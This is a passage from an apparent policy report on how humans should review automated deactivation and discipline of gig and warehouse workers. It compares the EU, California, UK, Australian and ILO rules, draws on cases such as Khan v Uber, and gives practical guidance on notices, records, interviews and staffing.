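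The Fair Work Commission has ordered reactivation in several other cases. In *Sajid Saleem Warraich v Rasier Pacific Pty Ltd Trading AS Uber* (2025), the reason was again a breach of the Code. In *Gopal Bandameeda v Amazon Commercial Services Pty Ltd* (2025), the Commission ordered Amazon to restore a worker's access and pay lost earnings. These rulings can't show how often platforms wrongly deactivate workers, because workers with weak cases may not apply and some disputes presumably settle.

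A platform can also satisfy a tribunal member that it followed the required procedure, even though nobody from the company witnessed the driver's conduct. Fair Work Mate's *the Applicant v Rasier Pacific Pty Ltd* (2026) describes a driver whom Uber deactivated after four complaints. At first instance, the Commission found that Uber had followed the Code by issuing warnings and preliminary notices, and that the deactivation was fair. The case later went to a Full Bench, the Commission's appeal panel.

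Platforms may be able to avoid the procedure in cases of serious misconduct. When the driver Al Hussein challenged a deactivation for "sexually inappropriate behaviour", Uber told the Fair Work Commission that the Code did not apply to serious misconduct and that the Commission therefore could not find the deactivation unfair. If an accusation were enough for this exception to apply, workers facing the most serious allegations would have the least chance to answer them. The Amazon ruling suggests that an accusation is not enough, since the Commission examined whether serious misconduct was established and still found the deactivation unfair.

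Where the Code applies, a reviewer must give the worker a chance to respond and consider the response, but written messages can be enough. This procedure brings out what the worker knows and can prove, but does less to uncover what a customer, a restaurant or the company's own support desk knows, unless the reviewer decides that considering the response properly means checking it with them.

### ILO Convention No. 193

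The International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN agency in which governments, employers and unions negotiate labour standards, adopted the first treaty on platform work on 12 June 2026. According to Human Rights Watch's *ILO adopts landmark treaty on gig work* (2026), the vote was 406 to 8, with 36 abstentions. The United States and New Zealand voted against the treaty, and the UK abstained.

Article 15, which De Stefano (2026) quotes in full in *The ILO Decent Work in the Platform Economy Convention, 2026 (No. 193)*, covers decisions generated by an automated system. Workers who ask must be able to get a written explanation, "without unreasonable delay", of significant decisions that harm their working arrangements or access to work. They must also have access to a review, "as appropriate", of decisions that withhold money due to them, suspend or deactivate their account, or end their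 work with the platform. Governments must ensure "appropriate human involvement".

The treaty covers employees and the self-employed, although a country may consider employment status when it applies Article 15. The article sets no deadline in days and does not expressly require a person to carry out the review. A government might argue that it had complied if staff supervised an automated review system and handled only unusual cases.

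De Stefano, a labour law professor, argues that this would not be enough. In his view, a second automated decision based on the same data and logic is not a real review, and a person must be able to consider the worker's explanation, examine the facts and reverse the outcome. His reading gives the word "review" a practical purpose, but it is one side's interpretation of a compromise. He discloses that he assisted the workers' group during the negotiations and wrote a draft convention for an international union confederation.

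The negotiating record will do little to resolve the disagreement. De Stefano notes that the employers' and workers' spokespersons settled Article 15 behind closed doors, so it has less of a record than articles the full committee debated. The ILO had also planned a non-binding recommendation with more detailed guidance, but negotiators ran out of time to finish it. Whoever applies the treaty will have to decide what "appropriate" means without that guidance.

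The treaty binds only countries that ratify it, according to the ILO's *How will the new convention n°193 promote decent work* (2026). The Dutch Treaty Database's *Convention concerning Decent Work in the Platform Economy* (2026) gives no date of entry into force. In September 2026, unions in Mauritius were still lobbying their government to ratify it, according to *Mauritius* (2026), a report by the international union federation BWI. For now, workers can cite the treaty in campaigns and negotiations, but a suspended driver can't use it to demand a review from Uber.

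### Employers' objections

Employers object that these laws cover too much. National Law Review notes that SB 947's definition extends well beyond generative AI and could include attendance analytics, productivity scores and customer ratings. Many firms would not think of these tools as automated decision-making. But the law excludes calculators, databases and spam filters, and employers must corroborate a tool's output only when they rely primarily on it to discipline or dismiss someone. An attendance score can also get an employee dismissed by mistake, so a law limited to advanced AI would miss many such cases.

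The complaint about vagueness is stronger. An employer that can't tell what counts as "primarily" may have to send notices and corroborate decisions in cases the legislature did not intend to cover, or risk a dispute in which it carries the burden of proof. Clear examples from the Labor Commissioner would help both employers and workers.

Cost was another point of dispute. The California Hospital Association's *Bill Tracker* says the association opposed SB 947 through a coalition, and describes a version from the summer of 2026 that would have required "an independent investigation" to corroborate a decision. By the time the bill became law, the association described it as requiring human review and corroborating evidence. The change made compliance cheaper but removed a duty that might have led someone to speak to the employee. Newsom had already vetoed a broader bill in 2025, so a stricter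 version might not have become law.

Checking a leave record takes minutes, while tracing staff at a locked apartment complex could take hours. According to its former managers, Amazon finds mistaken terminations cheaper than investigations. A $500 penalty will probably not persuade a large employer in that position to investigate, but punitive damages, legal fees or an order to restore lost pay might.

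Uber argued in the Dutch case that explanations help people evade fraud detection, and the same objection applies to these laws. The directive requires platforms to disclose the grounds for suspensions and the main parameters of their systems, including their relative importance. But it does not expressly require them to publish the exact threshold that triggers a flag, and courts must be able to protect confidential evidence. SB 947 is narrower still, since it gives employees a description of their own data and requires employers to anonymise information about customers and colleagues. Anonymising this information also partly addresses Uber's concern about exposing people who complain, although a driver may recognise a passenger from the details of a single trip.

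Speed is harder to reconcile with a fair hearing. A platform with good evidence of an assault will want to block the driver immediately, because passengers are at risk while it waits for the driver's response. The directive allows an immediate suspension if a human decides on it and the driver receives written reasons by the time it takes effect, but that person may decide in seconds from the complaint alone. In urgent cases, a platform could reduce the harm by suspending the driver first and hearing their response within a day or two, before deciding on permanent removal. Routine cases, such as late deliveries, are usually not urgent enough to justify skipping the worker's response.

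At the ILO, employers' representatives and a few governments argued for more flexible and less prescriptive rules. Flexibility is useful because a two-person courier firm can't run the same appeal process as Uber, and the EU directive also tells governments to avoid unnecessary burdens on small businesses. But wording such as "as appropriate" lets each government decide how much a reviewer must do, so workers for the same platform may get a hearing in one country and a form letter in another.

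### The laws compared

The last row concerns a reviewer who reads the file, including anything the worker has sent, but never contacts the worker or the workplace.

| | EU directive | California SB 947 | UK Articles 22A–22D | Australian code | ILO Convention 193 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who is covered** | Platform workers, including the self-employed; Article 11 excludes business users | Employees, not independent contractors | Anyone subject to a significant, solely automated decision | Employee-like platform workers after six months | Platform workers, including the self-employed |
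| **Decisions** | Restriction, suspension, termination and similar; explanations cover more | Discipline and termination | Decisions with legal or similarly significant effects | Deactivation; platforms dispute whether serious misconduct is covered | Unpaid money, suspension, deactivation, termination |
| **What a person must do** | Take the decision; the platform must also review it on request | Corroborate it if the employer relied primarily on software | Intervene if the worker asks | Genuinely consider the worker's response, with authority to change the outcome | "Appropriate human involvement" |
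| **What the worker is told** | Written reasons and a contact person | Software's role, human corroboration and a contact person; own data on request | That an automated decision was made, and information about it | The allegation, in a preliminary notice, then the outcome | Written explanation on request |
| **Deadline** | Reasons by the effective date; reply to a review request in two weeks | Notice with the decision | No fixed number of days in these articles | Response before the decision; outcome as soon as reasonably practicable | "Without unreasonable delay" |
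| **Remedy** | Correction or compensation; fines | $500 penalty per violation; court action by public prosecutors | Right to contest; regulator can fine | Reactivation and lost pay | Depends on national law |
| **Status** | National laws due 2 December 2026; three countries ready in late November | Applies from 1 July 2027 | In force since 5 February 2026 | In force | Adopted June 2026; binds only states that ratify |
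| **Could a reviewer comply without contacting anyone?** | Probably, if the platform provides a contact person | Yes, by checking the underlying data | Probably, if the worker can respond in writing | No, the worker must have a chance to respond first | Unclear |

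## Choosing who reviews and from where

Most of these laws let the employer choose who hears an appeal. The table compares five arrangements. Nobody appears to have tested all five on the same appeals, so the entries are judgements based on what each reviewer can see and whom they answer to.

| | Knowledge it brings | Independence | Consistency | Cost | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
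| **Central specialist team** | Patterns across many accounts, known software faults | Independent of the site but not of the company | High | Low per case | Confirms the file without asking anyone |
| **Local manager** | The worker, the site and the day | Low, especially if the manager proposed the sanction | Low | Few extra staff, but takes managers' time | Defends an earlier decision, or favours friends |
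| **Central decider with a local fact-finder** | Both of the above, if the decider asks the right questions | Fairly high | Fairly high | Medium | Accepts a slanted local report as fact |
| **Panel that includes fellow workers** | How people really do the job | Depends on who picks the members | Medium | High, with several people on each case | Members protect a colleague or defer to management |
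| **Outside adjudicator** | Whatever the two sides present | Highest | High if the adjudicator publishes reasons | Highest | Decides late and reaches few workers |

### Reviewers inside the company

A central team can do some useful work from the file alone. *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a consultation draft from the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens), describes a delivery company where an algorithm uses the customer's rating of the courier to select complaints for investigation. A person then checks whether the complaint is specific and serious enough, since a vague one may be an attempt to harass the courier. A reviewer in another country can do this as well as a depot manager. But a malicious customer can also invent details, and somebody has to hear from the courier to catch that.

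Another example in the draft shows what a local manager adds. An algorithm flags a warehouse employee as an underperformer for clocking in later than colleagues, and the reviewer quickly notices that the employee had a dentist appointment that day. A manager who approved the time off would know about the appointment, but a remote reviewer would have to ask or find it in a system they could open.

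But this manager may also have asked for the employee to be disciplined. A manager from a neighbouring warehouse would be more independent and would still know how the work is done, though not what happened that morning. This is cheap for a company with several sites close together. It does little to make decisions consistent, because each manager sees only a few appeals a year and may never learn how the others decide.

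Separating the investigation from the decision avoids some of these problems. The central reviewer asks someone at the workplace specific questions, such as whether the scanner was working or who approved the late start, and then decides. This arrangement is probably the best default for employers with physical workplaces, because it is the only internal one that gives an independent reviewer regular access to local facts.

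A remote review can still go wrong if the local fact-finder is the supervisor who proposed the sanction. The supervisor's summary goes into the case file, and the remote reviewer cannot tell what it leaves out. Where possible, someone else on site should answer the reviewer's questions, and the worker should be able to correct the answers. Platforms have no site manager to ask, so their reviewers would have to contact restaurants, customers or other couriers.

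Fellow workers are most useful as reviewers when everyone agrees on what happened and the dispute is about whether it was reasonable. For example, an experienced driver who has never met Ryan Cope could judge whether his slow deliveries on icy roads were sensible.

The drawbacks of panels depend on the type of case. Couriers who compete for the same shifts may not judge each other neutrally, and a passenger who reports an assault may not want other drivers to read the details. If the company picks the worker members, they may worry about their own accounts, and if the union picks them, the company may doubt that they will ever uphold a sanction. Drawing members from another city and letting each side reject one or two names would reduce the problems of competition and selection.

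### Representation and arbitration in Washington State

In Washington State, a union gathers the facts of a case and outsiders decide it. The scheme began with a Seattle ordinance that protected drivers against unwarranted deactivation from July 2021. A state law extended this protection, and since January 2023 agreements between the platforms and the centre that represents drivers have governed new cases. The Drivers Union, the state's largest organisation for app-based drivers, runs the centre. *FareShare* (Nagaraj Rao, Dalal and colleagues, 2025) describes the centre's work, based largely on an interview with two of its lead organisers and a lead attorney.

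Platforms must tell deactivated drivers how to contact the union. Drivers can phone, email, fill in a web form or walk into the office. Staff take down the basic facts and pass the case to a field representative, who often speaks the driver's native language. In an interview of up to an hour, the representative asks what happened, when, where and why, and collects screenshots of messages, emails and other evidence.

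Once the driver has signed the forms, the union's legal department asks the company why it deactivated the account. If the two sides cannot settle, the case goes to a panel. The panel must include a neutral third party who has experience in resolving disputes and is acceptable to both sides, but the law has no provision for including a fellow driver. The panel applies a just-cause standard, which broadly means that the company needs a good reason for the deactivation. It can make binding decisions and award back pay.

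The field representative interviews the driver before anyone decides the appeal, whereas Stephen Normandin got no interview when he appealed to Amazon by email. The representative is on the driver's side and so isn't a neutral fact-finder, but that is acceptable because the company also presents evidence and neither side makes the final decision. An employer that hired its own representative to do the same interviews would get similar information, but workers might be less willing to admit awkward facts.

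The union also helps balance the choice of arbitrator. A platform takes part in many arbitrations and a driver usually in only one, so a driver acting alone would know little about a proposed arbitrator's record. The union takes part in many cases too, so it can learn as much about the candidates as the platform does.

Organisers told Nagaraj Rao and colleagues that most cases settle before they reach the panel, so the possibility of a binding decision probably affects many more cases than the panel hears. Settlements save time but can leave the cause of the problem in place. If Uber pays a driver and restores the account without anyone deciding whether the fraud flag was wrong, the same rule may flag the next driver.

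The union's process takes a lot of work. Staff described the aim as a "night court" that could handle many people quickly. But before they had software to calculate lost pay, working it out for one driver took two to three hours on top of the interview. Seattle's labour standards office and a dedicated fund help to pay for the centre. The union reports a high success rate for drivers who qualify for its help, but they are a selected group. It also counts a case as successful if a driver whom the company rightly deactivated comes to understand why.

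Few employers would set up such a scheme voluntarily, since it lets outsiders overrule them. Colorado's 2024 law also provides for a certified organisation to represent deactivated drivers. Elsewhere, workers may have to rely on a tribunal, as the Australian Uber driver did at the Fair Work Commission. A company could still copy the intake interview, the part that would help its own reviewers most, without accepting binding arbitration.

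### What every reviewer needs

Whichever arrangement a company chooses, reviewers need certain powers and skills to be effective. The Dutch authority published its final guidance on 23 July 2025, after the consultation. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* (2025), reviewers must consider all relevant factors beyond the algorithm's inputs, and must have manageable workloads and real authority to override the algorithm. Digital Government's *Practical guidelines for algorithmic decision-making* (2025) explains that the final version offers examples and questions for organisations to work through.

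The guidance from Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, the Dutch data protection authority, mainly concerns people who take part before a decision is final, because their involvement determines whether Article 22 of the GDPR applies. In the draft, the regulator noted that the same points apply when someone asks for human intervention after an automated decision. It also warned that the document is not a checklist. An employer could answer every question in it and still make unfair decisions, for example because the productivity target is unreasonable.

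**Power to reverse the decision.** Formal authority may not be enough to reverse a decision. In one of the draft's examples, monitoring software emails a manager that an employee is underperforming. The manager sees that the alert concerns the wrong person, but nobody has explained how to correct the system. An appeals reviewer must be able to restore the worker's access and correct the record without asking permission from the team that made the original decision, because otherwise that team is still deciding the appeal.

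The reviewer should have had no part in the original decision, although the EU directive does not expressly require a different person. Preferably, the reviewer should also report to a different manager. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens warns of anchoring, the tendency to judge later information by whatever one saw first, and gives the label "potential fraudster" as an example. To limit this, a reviewer could read the worker's account and the trip records before seeing the fraud score or the first reviewer's conclusion.

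The draft also suggests mixing the reviewer's cases with those of randomly chosen people whom the algorithm did not flag. This would be especially useful in appeals, where everyone has been flagged. A reviewer who sees only suspected couriers might think three long restaurant waits in a week are damning. The records of ordinary couriers could show that such weeks are common.

The authority asks employers whether reviewers could make the decision without the algorithm. Reviewers also need a general understanding of how the algorithm reaches its results. One person may not have both kinds of knowledge, so the draft proposes a "team-in-the-loop", in which people who know the subject work with colleagues who can evaluate the algorithm. In Cope's case, the team might pair a driver used to mountain roads with an analyst who knows whether the expected delivery time allowed for snow.

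A team that covers twenty countries can't learn the local conditions in all of them, but it could assign each reviewer a region. A reviewer who hears in August about the locked gates in Phoenix would then remember them in October.

**The worker's language.** Many of the drivers who contact the Drivers Union are immigrants whose first language is not English. A driver who could explain a complicated evening clearly in Amharic may write only two sentences in English and leave out the decisive fact. If no reviewer speaks the driver's language, the company can use an interpreter for the interview. This also lets the reviewer ask follow-up questions, which a translated form does not.

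A remote reviewer needs the names and phone numbers of people at the workplace, working hours that overlap with theirs, and a company rule that sites must answer. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens recognises that reviewers sometimes need to contact the person concerned, for instance about missing information. It adds that people may experience such requests negatively and that further investigation can itself affect them significantly. A reviewer who wants to know how long an order took should therefore ask the restaurant about the order without mentioning that the company suspects the courier of stealing time.

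Reviewers need protection from penalties for overturning decisions. They may fear punishment for disagreeing with the software, and the company's financial interests may also put pressure on them. The draft describes an intermediary that assesses claims for insurers and tells its reviewers not to decide in the policyholder's favour too often. An appeals team is in the same position if the fraud department sets its targets or bonuses.

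Protection for reviewers need not cover careless work. A manager can criticise a reviewer for ignoring a police report, whether the reviewer upheld or reversed the decision, but should not count reversals as errors. The final guidance tells organisations to monitor override rates, the share of cases in which reviewers overrule the software. A low rate may be a reason to look at some cases again, but if the company sets a minimum or maximum quota, reviewers will have a reason to decide cases to meet it.

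### What people prefer in a review

People generally prefer to have a human rather than an algorithm review algorithmic decisions, but this doesn't mean human reviewers are more accurate. *Algorithmic Decisions, Desire for Control, and the Preference for Human Review* (Lyons, Miller and Velloso, 2023) suggests that people expect a human to be easier to influence and so more likely to give them a favourable outcome. In its online study, people with a greater desire for control over their lives preferred human review more strongly.

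A worker can have good or bad reasons for wanting to influence the reviewer. Normandin wanted Amazon to take account of the gates, and choosing a human reviewer for that reason would make the decision more accurate. A courier who had faked deliveries would also choose a human, hoping to persuade them, but that would not make the decision more accurate.

*Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (2026) reports a related choice experiment. Participants took the role of job applicants and, in each of eight rounds, compared two hiring systems whose features varied at random. They had to choose one, and they also rated how acceptable each was on a five-point scale.

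The systems differed in six features. Human involvement ranged from an AI deciding alone to a human deciding with the AI's suggestion. The share of qualified applicants wrongly rejected was 10%, 20% or 30%. The other four features were present or absent: a meaningful explanation, the option to request a human evaluation from the start, human re-review after a rejection, and an independent audit for bias. Because the features varied at random, the researchers could estimate how much each one changed the chance that people would choose a system.

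Stating the error rate separately is useful because it shows whether participants favour a system with human re-review even when both systems make the same number of mistakes. If they do, they may value the review for reasons other than accuracy, such as being heard, or they may assume that it would correct some of the stated errors. The researchers set the error rates themselves, so the experiment measures what applicants want but not how many mistakes a reviewer would catch.

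Workers' preferences still matter when a company designs an appeal process, because workers who expect a form letter may not bother to appeal. The Drivers Union's organisers said drivers particularly value "feeling heard, understood, and respected". A company should want that too, but a polite reviewer could make drivers feel this way without ever checking the facts.

### Staffing the review

Whether an appeal gets a form letter or an investigation depends in large part on how much time the reviewer has. The Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens) does not name an ideal time per case, because it depends on the context, but it considers human intervention less meaningful the less time a reviewer has. It also warns about daily targets.

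Suppose a company receives 1,500 appeals a month and each reviewer has 140 hours a month to spend on them. (These numbers are invented.) At 10 minutes a case, the appeals take 250 hours and need about 2 reviewers. At 90 minutes a case, they take 2,250 hours and need about 16. Ten minutes is long enough to reread the file and send a standard reply. In 90 minutes, a reviewer can usually phone the worker, check the worker's account against another source and write down the reasons for the decision.

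If each of the 14 extra reviewers costs $6,000 a month, the company pays an extra $84,000 a month, or $56 per appeal. Seattle's rules set compensation for an unwarranted deactivation at $200 a day when the platform did not provide the driver's earnings. Under a rule like that, a longer review would pay for itself if it shortened wrongful deactivations by an average of about seven hours per appeal. An employer that owes nothing for wrongful deactivations would not recover the cost this way.

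Sixteen reviewers would also have no time to spare. If a software fault doubled the number of appeals for one month, about 1,500 cases would be left over, and the team would never clear them because new appeals would already fill its hours. Workers without income would wait longer. The company needs some spare capacity, or trained staff it can borrow from other departments.

### Sorting cases by severity and dispute

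Many appeals need less than 90 minutes, while a few may need twice as long. Suppose that 600 of the 1,500 can be settled with a record that both sides accept, such as a renewed driving licence, and take 10 minutes each. Another 750 involve an ordinary dispute about the facts and take an hour each. The last 150 involve serious allegations or complicated evidence and take three hours each. The total is 1,300 hours, an average of 52 minutes per appeal, so ten reviewers could do the work and have 100 hours left for busy weeks.

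These figures don't include the time of the people who answer the reviewers' questions. If a local fact-finder spends half an hour on each of the 900 disputed or serious cases, that adds 450 hours a month, or a little over two hours per site for a company with 200 sites. This is manageable, but it should be counted in someone's workload, because otherwise the site manager will treat the reviewer's call as an interruption.

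Panels suit only some cases because they take so much reviewer time. By the same calculation, a three-person panel spending 90 minutes on each of 1,500 appeals would need 6,750 reviewer hours, equivalent to 48 full-time reviewers. Hearing only the 150 most serious cases would take 675 hours, or about five full-time reviewers.

Appeals should be sorted separately by severity and by whether the two sides disagree about what happened. Severity depends on what the worker stands to lose and on the danger to other people if the company wrongly reinstates someone. A courier may admit to missing three shifts and argue that dismissal is too harsh. That case is severe, but it needs a reviewer with good judgement about the job more than an investigator. When a rider denies being late for one shift, the facts are in dispute but little is at stake, and a short phone call may settle it.

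A severe case with disputed facts needs the most thorough review. The reviewer should interview the worker, contact people who were there, and have access to the records and to someone who can explain why the system flagged the case. If the company upholds the decision and the worker loses their job, an outside adjudicator should be available. Routine licence checks can stay with a central team because it would gain nothing by calling the depot.

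Software that sorts appeals by their wording could send the workers with the least information to the fastest queue. A worker who receives a vague notice may write only "I did nothing wrong", which can look as if the details are undisputed. It would help to ask every worker one specific question about the alleged event before sorting, and to let any reviewer move a case to a slower queue without affecting the reviewer's productivity figures.

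Small penalties also add up. Under an attendance points system, a worker may not think a single late arrival is worth appealing, and the company may reasonably spend only a few minutes on an appeal. Six months later, that late arrival may supply the last point needed for dismissal. If the worker appeals the dismissal, the reviewer should therefore be able to re-examine every entry behind the total, including those the worker did not contest earlier.

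## Gathering the facts the system did not record

A reviewer with plenty of time can phone the worker and still learn nothing useful. In July 2025 Uber twice phoned Zeeshan Aslam Khan, an Uber Eats courier in Australia, about a customer's complaint, and both times he described the wrong delivery.

The customer, a woman, had written that her courier asked her at 1am on a dark road whether she was alone and had family nearby, and wanted to add her on Snapchat. According to the call record in the Fair Work Commission's decision, the agent told Khan only that he might have made a customer uncomfortable on 16 July by asking personal questions. Khan had made 15 to 20 deliveries that night. He asked which delivery it was and whether the customer was female, but the agent refused to say. Khan guessed, and described a man who had seemed drunk and angry. The agent promised to include this in the review.

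Khan could not answer a complaint he had not heard, so the company should first tell the worker what the allegation is. It should then secure the records, hear the worker's account, ask someone who knows the site, check the account against independent records, and let the worker respond to anything new.

### Telling the worker what to answer

A useful notice gives the alleged act, its time and place, the rule it would break and the evidence for it. Uber could have written to Khan that a customer said he had asked her, at about 1am on 16 July, whether she was alone and had family nearby. A courier who received this notice could deny asking, or explain that he had asked whether anybody else was home because he couldn't find the door.

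The allegation should also stay the same from one message to the next, because whenever the category changes, the worker has to guess again which event it refers to. Uber first wrote to Khan about "inappropriate behaviour", then about personal questions, and finally about "multiple instances of sexual misconduct". The Commission found the last description wrong even on Uber's own evidence, because the questions in the 2025 complaint were not necessarily sexual.

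Privacy International's *Transparency and explainability for algorithmic decisions at work* recommends specific, personal reasons in plain language. A courier should learn how many deliveries the company expected on a given date and how many it recorded, not just that the work was too slow. The campaign group also wants companies to state whether software or a person made the decision, what that person looked at, and which inputs, if different, would have changed the result. That last item is especially helpful in an appeal because it shows the courier what to explain, such as three late deliveries on one evening without which the software would not have flagged them.

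Privacy International also wants workers to see their risk score, if they have one, and the percentage of workers in the same risk category, but this information would help less. It might expose a badly set threshold, but a courier who learns that 4% of colleagues are also "high risk" still doesn't know what to explain. The group itself gives a text message telling a driver his risk level and this percentage as an example of poor practice.

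Kumar and Narayanan, in their study of Indian gig work, propose a "Deactivation Card". Their mock-up, for a worker suspended over a selfie that didn't match, shows the policy clause, the order number, the image and the time of the selfie, and blurs sensitive data. A button on the same screen starts the appeal. The worker then sees a checklist of proofs, a place to upload them, the reviewer's name and the date by which to expect a decision.

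The card is a proposal, so its effect on appeals is unknown. But it would have spared Pa Edrissa Manjang from arguing about a face check when Uber had acted on his log-ins. Its 48-hour deadline is too short for a worker who needs a document from a restaurant or a hospital, whereas Uber's *Seattle Deactivation Challenge Procedure Policy* gives couriers 90 days. The card also asks workers to "explain context", which many will find hard to interpret. For a failed selfie, it would be better to ask where the worker took the photo and what the light was like.

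Uber's appeal screens already have some of these features. Uber says drivers can see the reason for a deactivation, review details and history, and upload video, photos or documents. It has also begun to let drivers respond to certain reports before it decides. In Seattle, however, it promises to give couriers the evidence for a deactivation when it replies to their challenge. The evidence would be more useful in the original notice, because couriers could then use it to write their appeal.

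### Saving the records

The company should save the relevant records as soon as the software raises a flag, without waiting for an appeal, because many are kept only briefly. In Kumar and Narayanan's mock-up of a privacy screen, for example, the app keeps selfies for 90 days and call data for 30. If a platform with those limits gave workers 90 days to appeal, a courier who appealed on the last day would find that the call data had been deleted two months earlier. Uber had this problem with Manjang's selfie, which it could no longer view when it reviewed his case.

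The saved copy should include the data that triggered the flag, the rule and threshold in force that day, and any messages or calls between the worker and support staff. It should also cover the hours before and after the event, since a courier may call about a locked gate well before the delivery counts as late. The fraud team should not choose what to keep, because it is likely to save what supports its suspicion.

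Ratings and scores keep changing, so a reviewer needs dated copies of them. HRD reports that Umair Ayyub, an Uber Eats driver in Canberra, met the 85% rating target after his final warning and lost his account anyway. A reviewer who saw only his latest rating would not know that he had met the target after the warning.

Longer storage conflicts with privacy, since the records include location traces and pictures of faces. A company can limit the intrusion by keeping only what concerns the disputed event, restricting access to the people working on the case, and deleting the records once the deadlines for appeals and legal claims have passed.

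Workers also need their records. A representative of the Washington drivers' union told Nagaraj Rao and colleagues that some deactivated drivers are completely locked out of the app and cannot retrieve their earnings for the previous 12 weeks. They presumably also lose easy access to their trip history and messages. A platform could stop someone from taking jobs but still let them read and download their records. The notice should also tell drivers to save dashcam footage immediately, because many cameras record over old files.

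### What a conversation recovers and what it misses

The Amsterdam appeal court treated Uber's interview with one driver as evidence that a person had really intervened. But an interview can achieve little if the interviewer withholds the allegation and doesn't react to the answers, as happened in Khan's two calls.

The main advantage of a conversation over a form is that the reviewer can notice and correct a misunderstanding. When Khan described a drunken man, the agent could have told him that the complaint was about something else. The Commission thought the mistake should have been obvious. Emilee Fairlie, the Uber manager who gave evidence, accepted that Uber could have guided him towards another incident that day. Khan repeated the story in his written response and in the second call, and nobody corrected him.

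In a good interview, the reviewer first asks the worker to describe the delivery or shift from start to finish. The reviewer can then ask about gaps, such as what happened between the pickup and the drop-off, who else was there, and whether the worker called support. Workers may not realise that a detail matters, so a courier might mention only in passing that the restaurant had two orders under the same name.

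The reviewer should decide only after the conversation. The day before the first call to Khan, Uber refunded the customer and wrote to her that "this behaviour will not be tolerated." The Commission read this as a sign that Uber had already decided he was guilty.

A phone call misses anything the worker did not see or can't describe well, such as the layout of a confusing apartment complex. Video can help when something is hard to describe. A warehouse worker can point the camera at a faulty scanner, and Manjang could have shown how dark it was inside his car. But a video call needs a good connection and a private place, and some workers won't want a stranger to see their home, so it makes sense to offer both phone and video.

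The reviewer also cannot reliably judge a worker's honesty from how they sound, because someone who has just lost their income may hesitate or sound angry whether or not the allegation is true.

A written record can also omit part of a conversation. Uber's transcript of the second call has time codes where words appear to be missing, including one where Khan describes what the customer was saying. The reviewer should keep the recording and send the worker the written record to correct.

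Remote court hearings are an imperfect comparison. The bail judges whom Angelova and colleagues studied saw defendants by video but seldom questioned them. The judges' poor record suggests that a live connection adds little if the person in charge has no time or inclination to ask questions. It doesn't show that video caused the poor decisions, because the researchers did not compare video with in-person hearings.

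### Language, disability and fear of retaliation

The notice needs to be in a language the worker reads well, because an interpreter at the interview can't help someone who misread the notice and never appealed. Kumar and Narayanan describe a law in the Indian state of Karnataka that requires platforms to explain, in Kannada, English or another language listed in India's constitution, how workers can get information about automated systems. Their study also found that companies use speech-to-text software to help recruits who have trouble reading and writing. The same software could let these workers dictate an appeal, if someone reads the text back to them to catch mistakes that could change the meaning.

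A phone interview excludes some disabled workers. A deaf courier may need to write or use a sign-language interpreter, and someone with a memory impairment may need the questions in advance. The company should ask every worker what would help them take part, so that nobody has to volunteer a diagnosis first. Sometimes a disability also explains the flag, for example when a back injury slows a warehouse worker's picking. The reviewer then needs to know how the injury affects the task, but rarely needs the full medical history.

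Workers may also hold back because they are afraid. One person whom Kumar and Narayanan interviewed said that platforms had deactivated workers for raising concerns or joining protests. Another said that workers could lose their place in a management-run WhatsApp group for complaining. These are individual allegations, but even if such cases aren't typical, they could frighten a witness. In the Washington union's experience, drivers are often wary of connecting their accounts to outside software, even to calculate their lost pay, because they fear the platform might retaliate.

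A colleague who knows about the faulty scanner may therefore refuse to give a statement. The reviewer could ask for something less exposed, such as a photo of the error message, or let a union representative collect it. The company could also promise in writing not to use a witness's answers against them. Some people will still stay silent, so the reviewer should not treat the lack of witnesses as proof that the worker is lying.

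Some workers lack documents. A courier may have no proof of a long wait, or may have sent an identity card away for renewal. Kumar and Narayanan's mock-up requires government ID as well as a new selfie, so a courier without the card could not complete the appeal. Privacy International recommends that platforms offer another way to confirm identity after a failed face check. This could be a live video call in which a person compares the worker with photos from when they joined.

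Migrants with uncertain immigration status have a further reason to avoid an investigation. A reviewer looking into a late delivery doesn't need to ask about anyone's right to work, and should tell workers and witnesses so at the start. If the dispute is about the right to work, the reviewer should explain who will see any documents before asking the worker to provide them.

### Asking people at the site and checking the records

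After hearing the worker, the reviewer should question someone who knows the place. This is easier in a warehouse than on a platform. Indian platforms used to have local staff whom workers could approach, but Kumar and Narayanan's interviewees said companies sharply cut the number of these staff after the pandemic. *Uber driver Michael was assaulted by passengers* (Ittimani, 2026) reports that Uber has only a few hundred local staff in Australia for tens of thousands of drivers.

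It helps to ask for facts before mentioning the worker's version, because someone who hears that version first may simply agree with it. For example, if a courier says a gate was locked at six, the reviewer can ask the building manager when it opens. An answer of "seven" would support the courier.

Sometimes the best evidence is in other workers' records. One person told Kumar and Narayanan about a company that reportedly kept enforcing performance targets while its warehouse was flooded. A reviewer who looked only at one worker's slow hour would see poor performance. If the reviewer also checked the records of everyone else in the same aisle and found that they had slowed down at the same time, the reviewer would know to ask what had happened there.

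Privacy International applies this idea to location spoofing, or faking a phone's GPS position, for instance to appear close to a busy restaurant. If a company suspends a worker for spoofing, the group wants it to state whether others in the same area also reported trouble with location data. The reviewer should also look at the raw positions, because most people don't report a brief fault. If a dozen couriers appeared to jump across a river within the same minute, the fault was probably in the app or the signal.

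If nobody else was affected, the suspicion remains, but the fault could still lie in the courier's phone. The reviewer can check whether the phone's recorded location has jumped before and whether its model has a known problem. The reviewer can also check whether the orders reached the customers, because a courier who was really across town could not have handed over the food.

The table applies the same approach to five common accusations. Each explanation is only a possibility for the reviewer to check.

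| Accusation | Possible innocent explanation | Who would know | Record that could confirm it |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Late delivery** | The restaurant was slow or a gate was locked | Restaurant or building staff, the support agent who took the call | Time the order was ready, support call log, delays to other couriers at the same address |
| **Suspected location spoofing** | The app, the signal or the phone gave a wrong position | Other couriers nearby, the app's engineers | Position jumps on other phones, fault reports, proof of delivery |
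| **Failed face check** | The photo was dark, or the worker's appearance had changed | The worker, a colleague who saw them that day | Original image, earlier checks, a new check on a live call |
| **Unexplained absence** | The company had approved leave, or the clock-in device failed | The manager, the leave team, colleagues on the shift | Leave approval, messages to the manager, door entry log, device fault log |
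| **Customer complaint** | The customer confused two workers, wanted a refund or misunderstood a remark | The customer, anyone else present | In-app messages, trip times, dashcam footage, a report the worker made at the time |

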